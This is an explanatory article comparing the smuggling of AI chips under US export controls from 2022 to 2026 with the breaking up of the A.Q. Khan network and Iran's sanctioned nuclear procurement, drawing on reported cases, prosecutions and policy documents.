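# AI chip smuggling compared with the interdiction of nuclear procurement networks

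## Export controls and how controlled goods are diverted

AI chip smuggling is the illegal movement of advanced processors to buyers, mostly in China, whom the United States bars from having them. Companies use these processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), in large numbers to train and run artificial intelligence models. The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022. A smuggling trade soon developed that moves them there through shell companies and through firms in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere.

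Governments had dealt with this kind of trade before. From the 1970s on, Pakistan and later Iran bought parts for uranium enrichment plants abroad under false pretences, and the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan eventually sold whole plants to other states. Customs officers, intelligence services and inspectors spent decades on interdiction, which means stopping a shipment or breaking up the network behind it, by seizure, arrest, infiltration or other means. How much that experience helps against chip smugglers depends on how similar the goods and the rules are.

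### What an export licence does

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular good to a particular recipient abroad for a stated purpose. Most goods do not need one. Those that do are mainly weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or weapons uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the dual-use rules. Whether a shipment needs a licence generally depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user (the person or body that finally uses the good) and the end use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026). For example, the same server can need a licence to go to a Chinese university but not to a German one.

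When officials review an export license application, they start from a published policy for that kind of sale. The policy may be to presume approval, decide case by case, or presume denial, which in practice is close to a ban.

The controls are weakest at the first step, where the seller judges whether a sale needs a licence. BIS sees the sale beforehand only if the seller decides that it does and applies. Many of the rules also depend on what the seller knows. In US law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape these rules just by ignoring warning signs. But a buyer who lies convincingly can keep an honest seller from learning the truth and help a less honest one claim ignorance.

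US controls can still apply to a good after it leaves the country. A re-export, the shipment of a good from the country that first received it to another, can need a US licence, and so can a transfer between two parties inside one foreign country. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022) noted that the 2022 chip rules covered exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, US law can also cover some goods that have never been in the US, if a foreign factory made them using US technology, software or tools. Without these rules the chip controls would have little effect, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips.

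US export controls apply abroad, but a BIS officer has no power to open a warehouse in Malaysia. Even an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that an exported good is in the place and with the user the exporter named, needs the host government's consent. The controls also leave a gap inside the United States. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire (2026) pointed out that Chinese firms' American affiliates can buy AI chips there without a licence, because a domestic sale is not an export.

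### The steps of a diversion

Diversion is the movement of a controlled good to a user, place or use that export rules forbid. It usually begins when someone who could not get a licence has another company place the order. That company may be a shell company, which has little or no business, staff or assets, or a front company, which hides the real buyer but may also do legitimate business. In one case summarised by Morrison Foerster, US prosecutors allege that four people ordered AI chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, and faked contracts to suggest that the end users were in Malaysia and Thailand.

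The goods then pass through a transit country on their way from the exporter to the real buyer. The best transit country has a busy port and enough real demand that the goods might plausibly stay there and one more order draws no attention. Prosecutors say that ALX Solutions, a California company founded 20 days after the chips began to need licences, sent them through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. A freight forwarder arranges transport and has no use for a server of its own, so a seller should be worried to see one listed as the final customer.

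Smugglers use false descriptions to get goods past customs, because officers check far more declarations than boxes. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case involving at least $160 million worth of chips. People in American warehouses allegedly covered the manufacturer's logo with an invented brand and declared the contents as "adapters".

The last step is the onward shipment, which is often the one that breaks the law. By then the original exporter's paperwork may be in order, and the company that received the goods may no longer exist when someone asks about them. Buyers of centrifuge parts worked the same way, often through Dubai.

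Some diversions skip most of these steps. An honest first buyer can resell to a dishonest second one. A good can also change users without being moved, which is why remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country over a network, has been so hard to regulate.

### Centrifuges and AI servers

A gas centrifuge is a tall, thin cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that molecules with heavier uranium atoms drift towards the wall. This leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in the lighter atoms that sustain a chain reaction. One machine separates very little, so a plant links thousands of them. States want such plants because they can make fuel for power reactors or, with further enrichment, uranium for the core of a bomb.

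An AI server is a computer that commonly holds eight GPUs joined by very fast links. Data centres connect hundreds or thousands of these servers to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), which announced that year's rules, gave military planning, signals intelligence, radar jamming and facial-recognition surveillance as reasons to keep the chips from China. Companies buy the same servers for chatbots, coding tools and advertising.

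Chinese firms also have an ordinary commercial motive. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, attributed the demand for smuggled chips to better performance, larger supply and more mature software than Chinese laboratories could get from legal chips. Of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 whose hardware was public, only two were trained on Chinese chips. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, or $50,000 a chip.

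### Many suppliers, or one

Nuclear export controls depend on agreement among exporting countries. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, and the main exporting states began meeting the next year to prevent a repeat. Their group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 member governments and keeps two lists. One covers goods designed for nuclear use, such as centrifuges and their rotors, which members export only under international inspection and other conditions. The other, agreed in 1992, covers dual-use goods such as high-strength steel, carbon fibre, machine tools and vacuum equipment. Members added it after inspectors found that Iraq had equipped much of a secret weapons programme with goods that the first list did not cover.

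The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, and its guidelines are not a treaty. Each government writes the control lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Members tell one another about refusals and agree to consult before approving a dual-use sale that another member has refused, so that a buyer turned down by Germany cannot simply try Japan. The arrangement is slow and lets some goods through, and several of the countries that mattered most to smugglers never joined. But its members broadly share its aim, and China has been a member since 2004.

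No comparable group of supplier countries backs the chip rules. Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of chipmaking machines, but nearly all the controls on finished AI chips are American, and they target one of the world's largest trading powers. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security responded to a complaint that foreign products would fill the gap by writing that it shared concerns about unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage. Washington relies on jurisdiction over the product instead of international agreement, which has allowed it to act quickly and to change its policy.

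It also leaves out the transit countries, as happened in the nuclear trade. Of the five countries that the newest chip rule singles out for diversion risk, only Brazil belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to its control list and required licences to send them to China. It justified the rule by citing weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The rule covered chips that were fast at both calculation and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia produced legal versions for China with a slower link, the A800 and H800.

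In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance per unit of chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. A change to the rules on buyers mattered more for smuggling. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Until then, a Chinese firm could use a Singapore subsidiary to buy chips it could not buy directly. The new rule gave such firms a reason to hide their ownership of subsidiaries.

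The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. This left exporters unsure which controls still applied. The uncertainty lasted until at least 31 May 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 headquarters rule remained in force everywhere.

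On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip one generation behind the best, to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Officials now judge applications for the H200 and its equivalents case by case instead of presuming denial. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A separate 25 percent tariff applies to such chips when they enter the United States for re-export.

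The permission covers only exports from the United States to users in China. The presumption of denial still applies to re-exports from third countries and to Chinese companies' operations abroad, so the same H200 may be lawful in Shanghai but contraband in a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia. Nuclear suppliers never opened a similar legal channel to the enrichment programmes they were trying to cut off.

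The latest rule went on public display on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication three days later, though the public may comment until 19 January 2027. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" throughout, in line with an executive order. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

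The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Previously, a buyer in Singapore needed no licence so long as it was not Chinese, so the control depended entirely on identifying who was behind the buyer. BIS can now examine such sales before the chips move.

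The other main change concerns renting chips. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. Chinese firms could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The new rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country.

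The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100-equivalents, a common unit for adding up the computing power of different chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), splitting a customer's work between data centres does not avoid the threshold if they are linked closely enough to work as one, and the control also covers later changes of use. Data centres already renting at this scale have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt, but the exemption may be hard to police at companies that also run chatbots.

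McGuire describes the rule as prohibiting China from renting large quantities of the chips it could not buy, but under the text officials will decide applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many they approve. BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, reported that Singapore's government replied the day the rule appeared, saying it does not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other states' laws. By 5 December Congress was working on three further measures, which McGuire expected to pass before the end of the year. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the ban on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months.

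### What "rare" can mean

A controlled good can be rare in the sense that it has few units, few makers or few legitimate buyers. It can be rare in one of these senses but not the others, so calling centrifuge parts rare and chips common is not enough to settle the comparison.

An enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges, while AI chips sell in the millions. This difference matters for any method that works by counting. One is material accountancy, in which nuclear inspectors check declared material against measured amounts and explain every gap. Another is location verification, a technical check that a chip is at or near the location its owner declared.

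Fewer companies make AI chips than make many of the parts and materials used in a centrifuge plant. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's, whereas firms in many countries can supply vacuum pumps or high-strength steel. Controls applied at the factory should therefore be easier to enforce for chips.

Centrifuge rotors have almost no use outside the enrichment industry, so an order from an unfamiliar buyer is suspicious in itself. Pumps and steel have many legitimate buyers, and nuclear investigators had to pick out the illicit orders among them. AI servers also have legitimate buyers wherever there are data centres. Whether tools that governments built for specialised goods can work on such a commercial product depends on which kind of rarity each tool relies on.

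## The A.Q. Khan network and how it was broken up

A.Q. Khan built his network to buy a centrifuge plant for Pakistan, and later used many of the same people to sell centrifuges abroad. Investigators know how the network operated mainly from one customer, Libya, which in 2003 and 2004 handed over what it had bought and described how it had bought it.

### From buying to selling

In 1972 Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm that did work for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. The firm had him translate German centrifuge documents. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defence research establishment, found that he had 16 days alone with them. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that he left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs and the contact details of nearly 100 companies that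 supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

The list of companies was probably as useful to Khan as the designs, because Pakistan could not make most of what a centrifuge needs. European firms readily sold to Pakistan. The Dutch government asked two companies not to deliver 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes, but it had no export ban to invoke, and they delivered them anyway. Khan later boasted that suppliers had "begged us to purchase their goods" (Los Angeles Times, *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, 2005).

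By the mid-1980s Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium and was moving to a faster centrifuge, which left Khan with surplus older machines. He reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services could not explain the orders and assumed that all the parts were for Pakistan. "We were very slow," said James Lawler, a former CIA officer who ran operations against the network, in an interview reported in The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network*.

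Khan's first known customer was Iran. It received centrifuge designs and samples starting in 1987 and about 500 older centrifuges in the mid-1990s, and it also bought from other suppliers on its own. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, shipped two containers of the used machines. He told Malaysian police that the payment, about $3 million, came in cash, in two briefcases (Inspector General of Police, Malaysia, 2004).

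Other governments were harder to persuade. Iraqi officials suspected a trap when an intermediary offered them Khan's help in 1990, and an audience in Damascus was cold to Khan in 1997. North Korea, however, probably received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute.

Khan wanted money, sympathised with pan-Islamism and resented Western controls. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, add a commercial reason for his exports, which gave his foreign partners more business. Some of those partners had grown rich on Pakistan's orders.

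How much Pakistan's government knew remains disputed. Khan's laboratory could use cargo planes, and customs officers did not inspect what it sent abroad. Breivik and Toft therefore find it implausible that officials knew nothing. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, say that Khan sold to Libya and Iran without government authority.

### The Libyan order

Libya asked for far more than any earlier customer. Its representatives met Khan in Istanbul in 1997, and that year it began to receive 20 complete centrifuges of the older model and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 two samples of the faster model arrived, and Libya ordered 10,000. Each has about 100 different parts, so the order came to roughly a million. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, calculated that a plant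 of that size could make enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. Libya also ordered a workshop to make parts itself, and it received drawings of a nuclear warhead.

The CIA estimated the price at $100 million. George Tenet, then its director, recalled that Americans mentioned this figure to the Libyans, who said they had thought it was $200 million.

Pakistan's stock of old machines could not fill such an order. Khan was also losing control of his laboratory. Pervez Musharraf, the general who took power in 1999, imposed audits on it and removed Khan as its head in March 2001. The network therefore had factories in other countries make most of the parts.

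### Who did what

Tahir organised the Libyan business from Dubai. He had met Khan in the 1980s while selling air conditioners to the laboratory, and his family's computer company became a front for shipments and payments. He told the police that the network was loose and had no fixed hierarchy. Khan dealt with its members individually, and most of them seem to have gathered only once, at Tahir's wedding. Albright and Rietz estimate that more than 50 people had important roles.

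The network's shipments were hard to trace beyond Dubai. Workshops sent parts there under false end-user certificates, and members of the network repacked them for Libya. Officials in the free zone checked little. Most of what inspectors later found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some of it more than once, but the makers' export papers named only a trading company in the Gulf.

The best-known workshop was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian factory with about 30 permanent staff that made parts for vehicles and the oil and gas industry. Tahir brought it what looked like an order from oil and gas companies in Dubai. In April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation, SCOPE hired Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, as its technical consultant. On Tinner's advice, it bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, of a kind that needed no licence, from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. Tinner collected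 the drawings whenever a part was finished and told the staff he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk with him.

SCOPE made 14 of the hundred or so kinds of part, which is probably what Albright and Hinderstein mean when they put its share at 15 percent. None of its parts moved. The police showed photographs of them to Malaysia's own nuclear experts, who could not say for certain that they came from a centrifuge. The order was worth 13 million ringgit, or about $3.4 million at the time. (Laufer gives $13 million, apparently through a confusion of currencies.)

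The Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE's managers had known nothing and that the company had broken no Malaysian law, because the country had no controls on such parts. American officials reportedly doubted that the managers had known nothing. Breivik and Toft also point out that the prime minister's son owned SCOPE's parent company, which is a reason to treat the police's conclusions with some care.

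Other workshops had more specialised jobs. Those in Turkey assembled electrical parts from components imported from Europe and elsewhere. In South Africa, the engineering firm Tradefin built the system of pipes that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and draws it off again. Johan Meyer of Tradefin worked with Gerhard Wisser, a German who owned another engineering company there, and Wisser's Swiss employee Daniel Geiges. They had help from Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who had once worked for Leybold, a vacuum equipment maker that supplied several secret weapons programmes before it reformed in the early 1990s.

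Friedrich Tinner, Urs's father, had dealt with Khan since the 1970s. He obtained parts from several European companies and sent them on through Dubai, while his other son, Marco, supplied machines to SCOPE. Most of the equipment for Libya's own workshop came from or through Spain and Italy. Seven or eight Libyan technicians travelled to Spain to learn to use one of the machines.

The network used countries inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including Turkey and South Africa, as well as countries outside it. Albright and Hinderstein argue that the two countries' membership helped the smugglers, because companies in other member states could send goods there with almost no check on their final use.

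### What was scarce

The Libyan plant needed a very large number of parts, but a good machine shop could make most of them. The network struggled with far fewer items.

The rotor, the tube that spins inside a centrifuge, needs a special steel and very exact work. Tradefin tried to make it and failed. By December 2003 Libya had received many parts for the faster centrifuge model but no rotor tubes under its main order, so it could not assemble a complete machine from them. The network may have found some rotors elsewhere. According to the Los Angeles Times' *German Trial Promises a Look Into the Nuclear Black Market*, an international inspector discovered that rotors for the Libyan project had reached Khan's operation in Dubai.

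Khan also had designs that few others could offer. Albright and Hinderstein call the network's library of drawings and manufacturing manuals the key to its success. A factory that knew nothing about uranium could make a single part correctly from a drawing.

Drawings could not replace experience, though. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) explains that nuclear programmes depend on tacit knowledge, which scientists gain through practice and cannot always pass on in instructions. Pakistan had stolen designs, foreign suppliers and an enormous budget, yet its centrifuges kept breaking and its plant did not run fully until 1984. Libya started with less and barely unpacked much of its equipment. People with the right experience could charge a great deal for it. A German prosecutor said that Lerch had provided "highly exclusive special knowledge" for €3.5 million (*German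 guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*, The Jerusalem Post).

Finally, Khan needed middlemen he could trust, and he kept going back to the same ones. Most of those active in the 1990s had already been investigated or convicted in the 1980s for supplying Pakistan. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had known Khan since university, was convicted in 1983 of sending him American equipment. In the 1990s his companies still averaged a shipment a week to Pakistan. Because Khan relied on the same people, the network was hard to join, but investigators had a fairly short list of names to watch.

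The buyer of a smuggled AI server needs much less help. The server arrives assembled and runs widely used software, so there is no equivalent of the missing rotor, and the buyer doesn't need a retired specialist to get it working. That also makes the middlemen easier to replace, since they need to know about shipping and paperwork but little about chips.

### How the network came apart

Dutch intelligence was watching Khan by the early 1970s. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could follow his contacts. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of seeking secret information, but the conviction was overturned two years later because he had never properly received the summons.

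The United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan during the 1980s and did not press the matter. In 1989 the CIA received reports that Khan was supplying Iran, but officials later believed the connection had lapsed. When American diplomats did complain to Pakistan about nuclear exports, its leaders denied them.

The Libyan order made Khan easier to watch. Pakistan's security services protected him and his laboratory at home, but the new suppliers worked outside their reach, and American agencies probably listened to the suppliers' calls and read their emails. The Los Angeles Times used a British government inquiry to reconstruct what the agencies learned. By April 2000 they knew that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. Five months later they learned that the network was mass-producing parts. In March 2002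 they concluded that it had moved its base to Dubai and set up production in Malaysia. By January 2003 the British thought it was too dangerous to let Khan continue.

Lawler said that the CIA also set up front companies abroad that sold deliberately faulty equipment to secret nuclear programmes. In June 2003 the Tinners signed a contract with a CIA front company that paid them $1 million. According to press reports, Urs Tinner began cooperating with the CIA in 2000 or 2001, but his father's testimony in a Swiss court suggested that he began only with the contract.

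In August 2003 British intelligence heard that a shipment was about to leave Malaysia for Libya, and American satellites followed it. In Dubai the network repacked the goods and loaded them onto the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Tripoli. On 4 October the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. By one account, officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and American military trucks took the cargo to a guarded warehouse. The five containers held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The Malaysian police later listed about 25,400 parts.

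The searchers left at least one container of centrifuge parts on board, probably the Turkish-made parts that Albright and Hinderstein say the operation missed. The container reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya, which was cooperating by then, reported its arrival. Tahir also claimed that two weeks after the seizure he sent another Turkish consignment to Libya through Dubai without trouble.

Governments kept the seizure secret at first. On 10 November officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 asked the Malaysian police for help with Tahir. On 19 December the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he was giving up his weapons programmes. By then American officials had shown Musharraf their evidence against Khan, and early in 2004 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, warned him that the United States would make it public within weeks. Pakistan detained Khan, and on 4 February he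 confessed on television, saying he had acted without the government's authority. Musharraf pardoned him almost immediately.

### What the seizure added to the talks with Libya

In March 2003, seven months before the seizure, one of Gaddafi's sons approached MI6 with an offer to talk. Libya wanted an end to the economic sanctions against it. The talks continued through the summer without a settlement. American officials involved in the case told the Los Angeles Times that the seizure finally persuaded Gaddafi to give up his weapons.

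The seizure gave the American and British negotiators physical proof to show Libya. They could demonstrate how much they knew about the centrifuges without revealing their informants or intercepts, which made it harder for Libya to hide part of the programme. Lawler recalled that Libyan officials admitted to a nuclear programme when the Americans presented the seized goods. The seizure therefore probably affected how much Libya gave up, and how soon, more than its willingness to make a deal. Nobody can know whether the talks would have reached the same result without it.

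The seizure kept few goods from Libya. The roughly 25,400 parts were about 2.5 percent of the million Libya needed, and its lack of rotors was a bigger obstacle. The agreement with Libya removed far more. Teams from the United States, Britain and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, went there to dismantle 500 tons of equipment and took away the warhead drawings. Libya also told them what it had bought from the network, which they could not have learned from any single cargo.

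### What happened to the members

Few members spent long in prison. In 2012 a Swiss court gave Friedrich Tinner a two-year suspended sentence and his sons Urs and Marco 50 and 41 months in prison, according to DW's *Swiss court ends nuclear puzzle* (2012). The sons had already served that time in custody. In South Africa, Wisser received an 18-year sentence and Geiges 13 years, but both avoided prison and spent most of a five-year term under house arrest. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Meyer, whose testimony had led to other arrests.

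Lerch's first trial in Germany collapsed after the court found that the government had withheld documents, as DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* reported. At a second trial in 2008, he admitted helping with the pipe system and was sentenced to five and a half years in prison, of which he served about two. The prosecutor said that Lerch had aided Libya but had not belonged to Khan's network, according to DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008).

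Malaysia held Tahir for four years under an internal security law without charging him, and Pakistan prosecuted nobody. Khan spent several years under house arrest and withdrew his confession in 2008, claiming that Musharraf had made him a scapegoat, as Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reported. He died in 2021.

The intelligence operation hindered the Swiss trial. The Bush administration pressed Switzerland to treat the Tinners leniently, and in November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of the evidence in their case, about 900,000 computer files. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from copies the order had missed. *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011), from the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, recorded requests for legal help to 18 countries. The president of the court criticised the United States for providing no help.

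The judges thought the Tinners' sentences too short but accepted the plea bargain, partly because a full trial might have failed. They found that the family took in 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir. In their view, the Tinners had helped the CIA mainly for money and out of fear of what would happen if they refused.

Members of the network had also begun destroying evidence in the summer of 2002, shredding papers and deleting emails when they realised that someone was watching them. After Libya's announcement, Wisser and Meyer exchanged text messages, including "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all", according to Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*. "The bird" may have meant their pipe system, which South African police found outside Johannesburg in September 2004, packed in 11 freight containers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found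 in Nuclear Network*.

### Watching the network or stopping it early

Robert Einhorn, who worked on nuclear proliferation at the US State Department until August 2001, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States could have shut down the part of the network it knew about whenever it chose. Officials who wanted to wait argued that an early move would catch only the known members, leave the others to rebuild, and might expose an informant or an expensive listening system.

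Several officials thought the outcome had proved them right. John Wolf, who was responsible for nonproliferation at the State Department when Libya gave up its programme, called it "a textbook case of government doing things right". John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, said he had never seen anything closer to a perfect intelligence operation, according to The Steady State's *The Recruiter's Recruiter*.

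George Perkovich, a nonproliferation expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, disagreed. "I don't see what was gained by waiting," he told the Los Angeles Times. He pointed out that Iran had obtained centrifuge equipment and knowledge, and nobody knew what North Korea had received. The newspaper found that Khan's warhead drawings reached Libya in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after American and British intelligence had concluded that he was running a smuggling ring. Wolf was not sure whether either government knew about the drawings before Libya revealed them.

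The two sides are partly talking about different years. Iran received its designs and most of its known deliveries between 1987 and the mid-1990s, when Western agencies had warnings but little inside knowledge. Arrests in 2000 would have come too late to prevent those transfers. An arrest in the Netherlands in the 1970s might have prevented them, and so might serious pressure on Pakistan after the 1989 reports. Officials held back both times partly for reasons unrelated to gathering evidence, and they had a similar reason in 2001, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda.

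The defence of watching the network instead of making arrests is stronger for the years after 2000, but still incomplete. An arrest in 2000 would have come before SCOPE made any parts, and Libya might have kept what it had and looked for another supplier. Yet three more years of watching did not uncover the whole network. The South African branch was discovered only in 2004, and the surveillance gave members more than a year to destroy their records.

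Waiting to break up the network did more harm through the spread of designs than through the spread of equipment. Libya gave up nearly everything it had received, although nobody could have counted on that in 2000. It also handed over the warhead drawings, but much of the design information existed in digital form too, and investigators cannot be sure they have found every copy.

The officials had time to wait because a centrifuge plant is useless until it is nearly complete. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya would have needed four or five years to assemble its plant and produce significant amounts of highly enriched uranium. An AI server is useful as soon as a data centre installs it, so investigators who let a shipment through to learn more about a smuggling ring give the buyer usable computing power.

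## Iran's procurement of nuclear parts under sanctions

Khan's network collapsed once governments had detained or exposed the few people who ran it. Iran's purchasing was harder to break up because the Iranian government ran it from Tehran. Foreign police could arrest middlemen and customs officers could seize cargo, but the officials who placed the orders kept working and looked for another way to buy after each loss.

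### From Khan's designs to Iran's own purchasing

After buying centrifuge designs from Khan in 1987, Iran tried to find the parts by itself. According to Corera in *The nuclear shopping-mall*, it struggled, and in 1993 it went back to Khan's network for machines and components. Albright and Hinderstein report that, by Iran's own count, its officials met with the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999.

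International inspectors first entered the enrichment site at Natanz in February 2003. They found a cascade, a group of linked centrifuges, in one hall and an empty hall next to it with room for 50,000 more centrifuges. Their Iranian escort said the know-how had come from the internet. A British inspector later recognised that the machines matched, to the millimetre, a design he had worked on at Urenco in the 1970s.

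A plant on that scale needed far more than Khan had delivered. Iran set out to make most of its centrifuges at home from imported materials and components, and in December 2006 the UN Security Council banned their sale to Iran. *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard et al., 2020) reconstructs one of the supply chains from emails and some 60,000 lines of chat that American investigators had obtained. Kalaye Electric, the company that built the centrifuge plants, passed its orders to Eyvaz Technic, a Tehran manufacturer that also made oil and gas equipment. Eyvaz asked small trading companies to bid, and the winner used a partner abroad to approach the supplier. Payments left Iran through banks in the United Arab Emirates and Turkey.

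Every layer of traders took a commission and slowed down payment, and the traders undercut and cheated one another. But because they competed, Iran could usually turn to another one. The foreign partners could also be persistent. In January 2007, US customs officers stopped a shipment from a Dutch company that supplied Iran's military, and the company allegedly carried on for months under a new name.

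### The goods that stayed hard to get

Iran could easily find much of what a centrifuge plant needs. Beginning in 2005, a Chinese trader, Sihai Cheng, allegedly sold Iran thousands of Chinese-made vacuum valves, switches and steel bellows, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*. Iran had more difficulty obtaining goods that it could not copy and that few companies in the world could make well.

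The rotor of Khan's faster centrifuge required maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Iranian engineers told inspectors that they could not make such rotors and had turned to carbon fibre instead, but high-strength carbon fibre was also hard to get. Albright and colleagues found that Iran had learned to make only the lower grades. Iran could not stockpile much fibre either, because raw fibre lasts between one and five years in storage.

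Few companies make the high-strength fibre, but many distributors resell it, and Iran's buyers went to the distributors. US prosecutors allege that one group bought from a broker in New York State and relabelled the fibre as "acrylic" or "polyester". A shipment through Dubai in 2008 apparently reached Iran. In 2009 British officials seized about three tonnes bound for Dubai. By 2013 the group had allegedly found a route through Tbilisi, Georgia, and two more large consignments seem to have arrived that way.

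### The MKS pressure transducers

A pressure transducer turns the pressure of a gas into an electrical signal. Factories that make computer chips and solar cells use transducers to control their vacuum equipment. Centrifuge plants need them because the rotors spin in a near-vacuum, and the transducers must also withstand highly corrosive uranium gas. MKS Instruments of Andover, Massachusetts, makes some of the best. Ian Stewart, who ran a research project on trade in such parts at King's College London, wrote in *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (The Diplomat, 2016) that fewer than ten companies worldwide made them.

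MKS could sell the instruments in China with an export licence, but it could not sell them to Iran at all. In February 2009 Eyvaz sent an enquiry for 790 transducers to a Tehran trader, Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili, explaining that it could no longer buy them directly in England. Jamili passed the enquiry to Cheng in Shanghai.

Cheng was lucky that employees at MKS's Shanghai subsidiary, led by its sales manager, Qiang Hu, had been diverting transducers since 2007. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012) describes two methods. Sometimes the group used a genuine customer's licence. MKS typically applied for licences to send each customer a fixed number of instruments over two years, often more than the customer had ordered, so the group could order the remainder in that customer's name and sell it to someone else.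 In other cases the group used a sham customer. MKS unwittingly obtained licences for Racy System, which supposedly made medical cleaning equipment but was a front company owned by a middleman, Wang Ping.

The Shanghai office kept two sets of books and showed the false set to auditors from Massachusetts. Hu and his partners charged their illicit customers about 40 percent extra on average. They diverted thousands of transducers, worth more than $6.5 million, and investigators never identified most of the users.

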